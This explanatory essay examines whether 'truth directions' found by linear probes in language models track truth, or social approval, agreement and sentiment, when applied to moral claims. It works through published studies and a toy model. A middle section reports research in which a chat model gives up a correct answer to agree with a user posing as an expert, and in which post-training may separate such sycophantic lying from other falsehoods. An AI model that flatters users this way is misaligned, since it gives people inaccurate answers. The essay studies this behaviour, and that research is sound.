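# Agreement, approval and sentiment as confounds of truth directions in moral probing

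## What is a truth direction, and what could it be mistaken for?

A large language model predicts how a text continues by turning the text into long lists of numbers and transforming them repeatedly. Since about 2022, researchers have searched these numbers for signs that models distinguish true statements from false ones. In many models, a single direction in the space of numbers separates the two fairly well, and researchers call it a truth direction. Moral probing applies the same tools to moral claims, such as "Stealing from the poor is wrong". When one direction sorts both facts and moral claims, the model may represent moral judgments the way it represents facts. The direction could also be tracking something else that true statements and accepted moral claims share, such as how often people say them or how much people approve of them.

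### From a sentence to a score

Given the sentence "The city of Paris is in France.", a language model first splits it into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each token's vector in turn, using information from the tokens before it but not from those after it. The vectors at a given layer are the model's activations there. Only the vector at the end of the sentence can hold a judgment about the whole sentence, so researchers usually take the vector of the final full stop. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct most closely, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

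A linear probe is a small classifier that receives this vector and nothing else. As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out, it has no access to the sentence itself. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, the probe's output is

p = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the activation vector, μ is the average vector over the training statements, w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w on labelled statements until p comes out near 1 for the true ones and near 0 for the false ones. The finished w is itself a vector, an arrow in the 4,096-dimensional space, and this arrow is the truth direction.

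Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain the idea with an imaginary model whose vectors have only two numbers. Suppose true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), the difference-in-means direction, which can serve as a probe without any training. The midpoint of the two averages is (2, 1). To score a new statement with the vector (4, 2), subtract the midpoint, which gives (2, 1), and take the dot product with the direction, which gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true. In a real case, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), fifty labelled examples are enough to compute a direction for correct answers.

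The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. If two true statements score 2 and 5 and two false ones score 1 and 3, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but scores the false statements higher. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on the plain sentences, but their AUROC on the negated ones was close to 0. Probes trained on plain sentences separated true from false in both kinds of sentence only in the middle layers. The early probes had found something that correlated with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in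 negated ones.

### Where truth directions came from

Early probes often failed in this way. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained theirs on statements about topics such as animals, companies and inventions, and reported high accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes, accuracy at the model's last layer was 83% on scientific facts but 41% on the same facts in negated form.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered with cleaner data. They used fixed templates to write simple statements about cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, and number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also made versions of the first two sets with "not" inserted. They then measured transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement separates true from false statements of another kind without retraining.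 In the two larger Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Truth looks like the obvious link, since numbers and Spanish vocabulary have so little in common. Marks and Tegmark also checked that their probes were not merely detecting probable text.

A later re-examination, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), tests how much of this transfer wording alone could produce, using a classifier trained on the words of the statements without any model's activations. After training on the city statements and their negations, this classifier scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, which is chance level, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. The probes had therefore found something beyond surface form. Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements was much worse. The wording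 classifier got every statement wrong, presumably because a large first number makes one kind of statement true and the other false. The probe for the 13-billion model scored 0.07, and the one for the 70-billion model 0.55. Probes can therefore transfer between distant topics and still fail between closely related ones, so success on one pair of datasets is weak evidence about another.

To test whether a direction that sorts statements also affects what the model does, researchers steer the model, adding the direction to its activations as it runs and watching its output. Marks and Tegmark gave models a list of Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked one, and shifted the activations by the amount that separates the average false statement from the average true one. On their scale, 0 means nothing changed and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently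 as it does true ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-in-means direction from the city statements and their negations reached 0.85. A probe trained in the ordinary way on the same statements reached only 0.33, though it classified the translations about equally well. High accuracy therefore does not show that the model relies on the direction the probe found.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar gap. Steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama model along a direction that sorted true from false in every domain they tested made it slightly worse at preferring right answers to factual questions, while most domain-specific directions made it slightly better.

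In concept erasure, researchers remove from the activations the directions that predict some label, then test what a new probe can still predict. In the two-number model above, deleting the first number leaves true and false statements with the same average, 1. When the averages are equal, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, a theorem that Marks and Tegmark cite in support of difference-in-means directions. Ying and colleagues erased whatever predicted truth in one domain, such as logic or fiction. Probes trained on other domains still classified statements from their own domains perfectly, but they dropped to chance on the erased domain and transferred to only some of the remaining ones. Domains appear to share some truth directions but not others.

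*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small model to show one way that learning to predict text could produce a truth direction. In its training data, true statements appear alongside other true statements and false alongside false, so a model that separates the two predicts the next words better. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. This is a plausible origin for a truth direction, but it would equally well explain a direction that marks what careful writers tend to write, since statements also appear together because the same sort of person wrote them.

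### From overlap to belief

One of the five domains Ying and colleagues studied was ethical, and probes transferred well between it and the other four.

1. A probe trained on factual statements also sorts moral claims, scoring those that people count as right above those that people count as wrong.
2. So the model has one representation that serves both factual truth and moral correctness. (Confounds threaten this step.)
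3. So moral judgments have belief-like status in the model: it holds them as something that is the case, in the way it holds facts.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a representation should meet, each to some degree, before anyone calls it belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should actually use it to produce its output. Transfer from facts to morals is evidence of uniformity, but a shared representation could still fail the other three requirements. Accuracy is especially hard to test for morals, because Herrmann and Levinstein would test it only on settled, unambiguous facts. They exclude "humans have free will" from such tests, and most interesting moral claims would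 have to be excluded too.

A confound is a property that correlates with truth in the data, so a probe can succeed by detecting it instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand, and so mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel. Their list of properties that a truth probe might have found includes "true and commonly believed" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". They argue that better data cannot remove all of these, because reliable labels require statements that nobody disputes. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own datasets cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe. One of the statements they label true is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", which the Russian government would dispute, so even this label follows a particular consensus about what to say.

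Moral datasets make this worse because their labels reflect consensus from the start. The ethical statements of Ying and colleagues come from ETHICS, a widely used collection of everyday moral scenarios, and their "true" class consists of behaviour that people generally recognise as ethical. For example, labelling "I told the jury the correct information" as true means that telling the jury the truth is good conduct, not that anyone did so. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) draws on the same collection and treats its labels as a normative reference, explicitly not as objective moral truth. So when a probe carries over from factual statements to these sentences, the labels mark truth in the first set and approval in the second, and the probe could be detecting either property in both.

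### Four properties that go along with truth

Common assertion is how often or how widely people state or believe a claim, whether or not it is true. Models learn from text that people wrote, so this property is present throughout their training data.

Agreement means that the model goes along with a claim, a user, a persona or an instruction. Unlike common assertion, it depends on the conversation. For example, a model may answer a question correctly when asked neutrally but repeat a user's wrong answer when that user mentions a doctorate in mathematics. Researchers call this sycophantic agreement.

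Social approval is a community's endorsement of an act or a claim. The community may be as small as the group of raters who labelled a dataset. For moral sentences, it matters a lot which of the two the community endorses.

Valence is how positive or negative a word, sentence or thing is. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a single axis inside models that represents both "good" and "true", although valence seems the least like truth of the possible confounds.

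In ordinary factual datasets, these properties mostly rise and fall with truth or do not vary. A few invented sentences are enough to separate them. Agreement requires a conversation, so each sentence in the table comes with an imagined one.

| Sentence | True? | Commonly asserted? | Does the model agree? | Socially approved? | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stealing from the poor is wrong." | The point at issue | Yes | Yes: a user says it and the model concurs | The claim is, the act is not | Negative |
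| "Everyone in this town is kind and brave." | False | Rarely | Yes: the mayor says it and the model plays along | Yes, as a compliment | Positive |
| "Everyone you love will die." | True | Widely believed, seldom said | No: a user denies it and the model backs the denial | No, it is unkind to say | Negative |
| "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." | False | Yes | No: a user says it and the model corrects it | Neither way | Neutral |

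The sentence about stealing is the useful one for moral probing because its words are negative and it condemns an act that people disapprove of, yet nearly everybody endorses the claim. A probe that tracked valence or approval of the act would classify it as false. If a truth probe scores it high, those two explanations become less likely, at least for sentences of this form. The probe could still be tracking how often the claim is asserted, agreement with it, or approval of it, because each of these also predicts a high score.

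The other sentences can rule out these alternatives one at a time. A probe that scores the Great Wall sentence low is not simply following what people commonly say, and one that scores the compliment to the town low is not following approval. The templates about cities and Spanish words contain no sentences like these. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) call for training data that breaks the link between truth and the properties that accompany it, such as common belief and approval.

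The form of the moral sentences also determines which confounds an experiment can rule out. For example, "I told the jury the correct information" describes approved conduct in mildly positive words without making any claim about right and wrong. Approval of the act, valence and the dataset's label all agree for this sentence, so a high score on it could reflect any of them.

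## What happens when truth probes are applied to moral claims?

Ying and colleagues found transfer between factual and moral claims, which could come from a shared representation of truth or of consensus. How much the transfer supports either explanation depends on how they built their data and where else their probes succeeded or failed.

### Transfer among five kinds of truth

Gemini-3-Pro, a Google language model, wrote several hundred true claims of each of four kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical ("99 < 100") and fictional ("Peter Pan can fly"). It then wrote false versions, for example by adding "not", swapping in a wrong term or changing a number. After manual filtering, each kind had about 600 true and 600 false claims. The ethical claims are 4,000 scenarios of under 100 characters from the ETHICS collection.

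For the four factual kinds of truth, each example is a short chat in which the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the claim. Ying and colleagues took the activations at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open chat model, and averaged them over the whole reply instead of using only the final full stop. They chose these settings because they gave the best transfer between kinds of truth, so the transfer they report is near the highest they could have found in this model.

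Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and probes trained on any one of the five kinds transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern. So the first step of the argument from overlap to belief holds, at least for these data, but whether the second step follows depends on what the ethical labels measure.

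### Where the moral labels come from

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) describe how they built ETHICS. For the short everyday scenarios, they asked Mechanical Turk workers to write one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. Five other workers then relabelled each scenario, which was kept only if at least four agreed. The researchers also steered workers away from divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

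A verdict therefore counts as "true" in this set only because the raters endorsed it. A probe that tracked moral truth and a probe that tracked approval would give the same answers on all 4,000 examples. More data of the same kind would not help, because the filtering removed the cases where the majority view and the right answer are most likely to differ. The Commonsense Norm Bank, another large collection, would not provide an independent check either, because part of it comes from ETHICS, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

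The workers were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When ten English-speaking workers from India relabelled each short test scenario, their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. Agreement on the labels is thus fairly wide, but the cases were chosen for being easy.

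The "ethical" label is also slightly broader than the word suggests. Workers were asked only for acts that were *not clearly wrong*, and many such acts are just ordinary. The labels therefore separate acts that people condemn from everything else, so if a probe is tracking social attitudes here, it may be tracking disapproval more than approval.

Valence may also be a confound. Hendrycks and colleagues call the task a difficult variation of sentiment prediction, in which a model predicts whether people would react positively or negatively to an event. They tested a simple baseline that averages the vectors of the words in a scenario and ignores their order. It classified 62.9% of the ordinary test scenarios correctly, where guessing gives 50%. BERT-large, a 2018 language model that they trained further on the task, reached 88.5%. On a harder test set, from which they had removed examples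 that were easy for two small models, the baseline fell to 44.0%. The words in a scenario therefore carry some information about its label, which could raise the accuracy of a probe that tracked only pleasant and unpleasant words.

### Why the verdicts matter

For ethical examples, the user describes an act, such as "I told the jury the correct information", and the assistant replies either "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." The probe is applied to the activations of this reply. The reply is true when its verdict fits the act.

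This format can rule out plain valence as an explanation. Suppose a probe tracks only how positive the text is, and its score is the sum of a value for the act (−3 if bad, +3 if good) and a value for the verdict (−1 for "wrong", +1 for "not wrong").

| Act | Verdict | Label | Valence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I kicked my dog" | "This is wrong." | True | −4 |
| "I kicked my dog" | "This is not wrong." | False | −2 |
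| "I told the jury the correct information" | "This is wrong." | False | +2 |
| "I told the jury the correct information" | "This is not wrong." | True | +4 |

The true example at +4 scores above both false ones and the true example at −4 scores below both, so a probe that only added up sentiment would have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. Other numbers would give the same result, because the two true scores and the two false scores always have the same midpoint.

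The calculation assumes that all four combinations are equally common. The 4,000 examples could instead consist of 1,500 good acts called "not wrong", 500 bad acts called "wrong", 1,500 bad acts called "not wrong" and 500 good acts called "wrong". There would still be 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims, but three quarters of the true claims would describe good acts, compared with one quarter of the false ones. A probe that tracked only the valence of the act would reach an AUROC of 0.75.

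Ying and colleagues report the total of 4,000 but not the count for each combination. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used the released data in a study of steering, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They describe it as balanced pairs of true and false statements, and in their version every prompt has one desired and one undesired completion. In the ethical set, each act would then appear with both verdicts. The set is therefore probably balanced, but counting the four combinations in the released files would settle it.

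If the set is balanced, the probe can succeed only when the model has carried information about the act forward into the reply and combined it with the verdict, because the replies contain the same few words whether the claim is true or false. A probe that tracked "not" would do fairly well on the factual sets, where many false claims are true ones with "not" inserted, but it would be at chance on a balanced ethical set. A wording-only baseline, like the one in *How High Is 0.6?*, would show how much such cues contribute within the factual sets, but Ying and colleagues do not report one.

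The remaining explanation is that the probe tracks whether a verdict fits an act, and a verdict can fit in ways other than being true. Most people would say "This is wrong" to someone who had kicked a dog, and would approve of hearing it said. The model would probably generate the same reply. Consensus, social approval and the model's own expectations therefore all predict the same label as truth does.

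### When the reply goes along with the user

Two of the study's tests separate truth from going along with someone, though both use only factual material. For the sycophancy test, Ying and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, first neutrally to find the model's own answer, and then after a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular option. The 70-billion-parameter model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases, less often when it had been confident in its own. Ying and colleagues paired each case where the model switched with one in which the same expert asked the same question but favoured the model's original answer.

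Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these pairs, barely better than guessing. They scored about the same on the questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so confusion about the facts does not explain the result. The model ends up agreeing with the user in both halves of each pair, so a probe that tracked agreement would score 0.5, while a probe that tracked truth should score much higher. The observed score is close to what a probe that tracked agreement would get. But a truth probe might also fail here because the reply merely names an option, such as "(D)", and looks very different from the sentences the probe was trained on.

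The other test inverts the user's expectations. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so the user wants a false statement and a true one counts as a lie. Under these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked compliance with the request should score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truth again scored about 0.55, which suggests that they follow neither property cleanly. A probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its output would give 0.72, so it had apparently learned, in part, to score false statements high.

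A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including the two it would otherwise have missed. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though training on one domain does not find it, but they allow that it may be a blend of several domain-specific directions. A linear probe with thousands of weights and labelled examples from every domain could well learn such a blend, so its success is weak evidence that the model has a single notion of truth.

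The researchers then compared chat models with their base versions, which have not had post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the factual sets and tested on sycophancy reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may be why chat models flatter users more. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap appeared only when the probes were regularised more strongly, which keeps their weights smaller.

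Pandey (2026, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*) found better transfer between factual falsehood and sycophancy by restricting the probes to a part of the activations that both tasks use, reaching an AUROC of 0.83 in a Gemma model. The low figures may therefore partly reflect how the probes were built.

The base-versus-chat comparison leaves out the ethical set. This is a limitation because post-training often rewards models for replies that human raters like, so approval would be most likely to change how a model represents moral claims at that stage. If the transfer between facts and morals were much stronger after post-training than before, approval would become a more plausible explanation for it.

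### What the geometry adds

Ying and colleagues also asked why some probes transfer and others do not. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For most pairs of truth probes it was close to 0, even for pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The cosine can be low for such pairs because the model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Differences between two probes along the other dimensions lower the cosine but barely affect how either probe scores a statement.

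They therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance of the test data, a measure usually called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. For example, two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −24/26, or about −0.92, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the first dimension has a variance of 100 in the test data, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted measure is 99.75/100.25, or about 0.995, and the probes rank almost every statement the same way.

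Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. On five kinds of simulated data, it accounted for at least 95%.

The fit is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, with aᵀΣa as the variance of probe a's scores. When one probe was trained on the test domain and classifies its statements almost perfectly, correlating with that probe is nearly the same as correlating with the labels. The measure is good for comparing probes, but a high value between a factual probe and an ethical one would only repeat the information in the transfer result, without showing what the two probes share.

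### Erasure and steering

The erasure experiments test whether this shared part consists of one direction or several. The researchers first trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The best of the resulting directions classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. They then removed these general directions and repeated the procedure within single domains. Most of the new directions worked well on their own domain but hardly better than chance on any other, so the activations still contained domain-specific information after the general directions were removed.

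In the second experiment, the researchers erased single domains, and probes still transferred to some of the remaining domains but not to others. To explain this pattern, they treated the activations as divided into parts, each shared by a particular group of domains, and calculated how large each part would have to be to reproduce the observed scores. The largest parts were shared by three to six domains, and one of their examples is a part shared by ethical, definitional and logical claims.

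I would not rely much on this example, because the calculation penalises the total size of the parts and counts each part once however many domains share it, which favours broad sharing. The grouping is still interesting because definitional and logical claims are true by rule or convention, regardless of how the world is. If moral verdicts share more with these claims than with empirical facts, the common factor could be conformity to a rule.

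Neither experiment can separate truth from approval in the moral set. Erasure removes whatever predicts the label, so when the same label means both "true" and "endorsed by raters", it removes the information about both.

The researchers measured the slight effects of steering on 1,024 factual questions with checked answers. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and calculated how adding a truth direction to the model's processing changed the log ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's. Domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, making the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the right answer, at about +0.10 for domain-specific directions and −0.11 for the general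 one.

Steering along the general direction made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one. Ying and colleagues think this direction mixes factual truth with features related to sycophancy. Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. One would also expect the general direction to do harm if it tracked something that merely accompanies truth. Since the effects are small and all the questions are factual, the experiment doesn't show whether models use any shared direction when they make moral judgments.

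Bhattarai and Alhanai did steer with the ethical set. In six chat models, they built a steering direction from half of each dataset and measured how strongly it shifted the model towards the desired answers in the other half. Steering worked better where the activations for the two kinds of answer were further apart relative to their spread. For the five truth datasets together, the correlation between this separation and steering ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 across models. They give no separate result for the ethical set, and the desired answer there is still the one the raters endorsed.

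### Harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use a different kind of probe and apply it to statements about social groups. They label the statements "safe" or "harmful", which makes the moral element explicit. Some pairs contain independent statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In other pairs the statements differ only by a "not", as when one calls a group inferior and the other denies it.

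Their method, contrast-consistent search, is trained without labels for which statements are true. It adds "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, then trains a linear probe so that the two scores add up to about 1, with one of them close to 0, because a statement and its denial cannot both be true. The final score of a statement is the average of its "Yes" score and 1 minus its "No" score. In one of their worked examples, a safe statement scores 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and its harmful counterpart scores 0.11 and 0.89. The final scores are 0.92 and 0.11, so the probe separates the pair.

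They add two checks on whether these scores are consistent. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements of a pair or rejects both. In the example, it is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89, or about 0.17, which is low on a scale from 0 to 2. Polar consistency falls below zero when the probe scores the safe statement higher in the "Yes" copies and the harmful one higher in the "No" copies, or the reverse.

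In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the method separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy in about half of the layers and at least 75% accuracy in 28% of them. In smaller models, only 1.6% of layers reached 75%. Instruction-tuned models separated the statements better and contradicted themselves less.

The word "not" alone cannot explain the separation. In the set built entirely from "not" pairs, it appears in 52.8% of harmful and 47.5% of safe statements, so guessing from it would be right only about 53% of the time. A second test replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which leaves a sentence looking similar but doesn't reverse its meaning. The two checks changed far more under this replacement than between the two ways of writing pairs. For the contradiction index, the average difference was 0.322 under the replacement and 0.073 between the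 two ways of writing pairs. In the larger models, the probes therefore appear to respond to how "not" changes a statement's meaning.

This is good evidence against the crudest form of the valence confound, since a claim that a group is inferior and its denial contain the same unpleasant word. It is weak evidence against an approval confound, because most people who condemn the claim approve of its denial, so "not" reverses approval as well as truth. Instruction tuning may have improved the results by making the models' beliefs more coherent, or by teaching them more firmly which statements are acceptable. Sadiekh and colleagues also trained their probes on harmful and safe statements, so their study does not test whether a direction learned from neutral facts would separate the same pairs.

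Pandey compared two directions, one for agreeing or disagreeing with contested opinions, which have no factual answer, and one for factual correctness. In five models the two were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14, which Pandey takes as evidence against a single truth direction that covers both. But Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity, the measure Pandey used, was also close to zero for pairs of factual probes that transferred almost perfectly. A transfer test or the covariance-weighted measure would be more convincing.

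## How can a probe trained on truth come to read approval instead?

A probe trained on factual claims can sort moral claims even if the language model represents truth and approval entirely separately. If approval usually accompanies truth in the training data, training puts some of the probe's weight on approval, and that may be enough to sort moral claims.

### A model with two directions

Suppose that a language model represents truth along a direction t and approval along a direction a. Each statement is either true (T = 1) or false (T = −1), and people either approve of it (A = 1) or disapprove (A = −1). Its activation vector is

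h = T·t + A·a + noise

Half of the training statements are true, and truth and approval match in a share p of the true ones and the same share of the false ones. Among the true statements, A is 1 in a share p and −1 in the rest, so its average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The average activation of the true statements is therefore t + (2p − 1)a, and that of the false statements is the same vector with its sign reversed. Subtracting one from the other gives twice t + (2p − 1)a. Since the length of a probe doesn't change how it ranks statements, the difference-in-means direction is

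w = t + (2p − 1)a

The labels recorded only truth, but the direction contains approval unless p is exactly one half.

For example, let truth and approval match in 90% of the training statements, so that p = 0.9 and w = t + 0.8a. Let t and a have length 1 and stand at right angles, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. Now take moral claims that the model represents as approved or disapproved but not as true or false, so that their activations are just A·a plus noise. Approved claims score 0.8 on average and disapproved ones −0.8, a gap of 1.6. The noise in one score has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 + 0.8²) = 0.64, and the difference between two independent scores has one of 0.64 × √2 = 0.91. The chance that a random approved claim outscores a random disapproved one is

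AUROC = Φ(1.6 / 0.91) = Φ(1.77) ≈ 0.96

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. The probe sorts the moral claims almost perfectly, although they carry no truth signal at all.

A probe trained on these moral claims would also transfer to the factual statements. It would point along a and sort them with an AUROC of 0.90, because approval usually matches truth there. The two probes would look related, since the cosine similarity between w and a is 0.8/1.28, or 0.62. So a researcher could find good transfer both ways and fairly similar probes in a model whose truth and approval directions are perpendicular.

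Testing the factual probe on more statements like those it was trained on would hardly reveal the problem, because its AUROC would be 0.994, compared with 0.998 for a probe that pointed exactly along t. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds the same pattern in real classifiers, which often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but aren't necessary for it.

### The choice of probe changes the size of the error

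The difference-in-means direction uses only the two class averages and ignores how much the statements vary around them. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by dividing by the variance within each class. It is the same as the covariance-corrected probe that Marks and Tegmark recommend when the test and training statements come from the same source.

In the example, the only variance along t within a class comes from noise and is 0.5² = 0.25. Along a, the true statements also differ in approval, which adds 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, for a total of 0.61. The weights become 1/0.25 = 4 for truth and 0.8/0.61 = 1.31 for approval, so the corrected direction is t + 0.33a. Approval gets less weight because it disagrees with truth on 10% of the statements, which makes it the less reliable guide. With the corrected direction, the AUROC on the moral claims falls from 0.96 to 0.81.

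| Share of training statements where truth and approval match | Difference in means, AUROC on moral claims | Linear discriminant analysis, AUROC on moral claims |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The correction helps a lot when truth and approval are partly correlated, but not at all when they always match, because the data then contain no examples that separate the two. Most collections of simple facts are probably close to a perfect match, since few include unwelcome truths or popular falsehoods.

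The corrected probe's AUROC is still 0.81, even though approval has only a third of the weight of truth, because AUROC depends only on ranking. When claims differ only in approval, a small leftover weight on approval can sort them. The size of the gap is more informative. With the corrected probe, approved and disapproved moral claims are 0.66 apart on average, while true and false factual statements are 2.5 apart. Reporting both gaps on the same scale can show that the probe separates the moral claims only weakly, even though it ranks most of them correctly.

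*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies almost the same model but uses logistic regression as the classifier. In its simulation, a misleading feature matches the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples, and its values are five times as large as those of the real feature. Ordinary logistic regression does badly on test data where the misleading feature matches the label only half the time. It penalises large weights, which favours the misleading feature because a feature with large values needs only a small weight to separate the classes. The probe can then fit the exceptions using random variation in the remaining dimensions, provided there are enough of them. Language models usually have enough. For example, Marks and Tegmark used only 354 negated Spanish translations, and each vector contains thousands of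 numbers.

Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and a large feature no longer has an advantage because of its size. Whitening made the classifier nearly perfect when there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples, and it helped a great deal when there were more. They also derive a formula for the weights after whitening. In the example above, the formula gives approval 0.33 times the weight of truth, the same as in linear discriminant analysis. In their simulation, where the noise around the real feature is much smaller, the ratio is below 0.01. A probe therefore relies more on a substitute for truth when the truth signal is weak.

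That could matter for probes trained on obscure facts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found that a single truth direction in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached an AUROC of 0.94 on common facts, but 0.79 on a collection where the model could complete only 32% of the facts correctly.

The size of the approval signal matters for difference-in-means probes too. If a is twice as long as t in the example, the factual probe still has an AUROC of 0.98 on data like its training data, but it scores a false, approved statement above a true, disapproved one more than 99.9% of the time. The probe mostly measures approval, which is hard to tell from its accuracy on data like its training data.

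The difference in means can still be a good choice. Marks and Tegmark prefer it partly because logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction when another feature overlaps with that direction but varies independently of truth. This is the case at p = 0.5, where approval doesn't predict truth in the training data and the difference in means points exactly along t. If t and a are not at right angles, however, balanced data are not enough to stop the transfer. With a cosine similarity of 0.3 between them and p = 0.5, the difference-in-means probe would still sort the moral claims with an AUROC of 0.80, and the corrected probe with 0.57. The overlap is then in the language model itself, which raises the question of why the model represents truth and approval in similar directions.

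*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a probe may use a feature that merely correlates with a concept, even when the concept's own features fully determine its label. A probe trained on truth may therefore also use approval if the two correlate, even when truth alone predicts the labels perfectly.

### Negation, where researchers caught the error

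The same thing has happened with the word "not", a much simpler feature than approval. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt probes and trained them on affirmative statements, and the probes did worse than chance on negated facts. They then trained new probes on every affirmative dataset, including the affirmative versions of the test statements, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53% to 60%.

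In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. Along a general direction g, true statements differ from false ones whether or not they contain a "not". Along a polarity-sensitive direction q, true and false statements also separate, but negated statements do so the opposite way round. With P = 1 for affirmative statements and P = −1 for negated ones, this gives

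h = T·g + (T·P)·q + noise

The model above also applies with T·P in place of approval. T·P is 1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 if it would be false. For "The city of Paris is not in Australia", T is 1 but T·P is −1, because "The city of Paris is in Australia" is false. T and T·P are always equal in affirmative statements, so p = 1 and the difference-in-means direction is g + q. When this probe scores negated statements, g raises the scores of true ones and q lowers them. If q is longer than g, true negated statements score lower than false ones.

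The same reasoning may explain why 550 negated statements had so little effect. The affirmative training sets contained about 16,000 statements, so T and T·P still matched in about 97% of the data. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, p would fall to one half and the difference in means would point along g.

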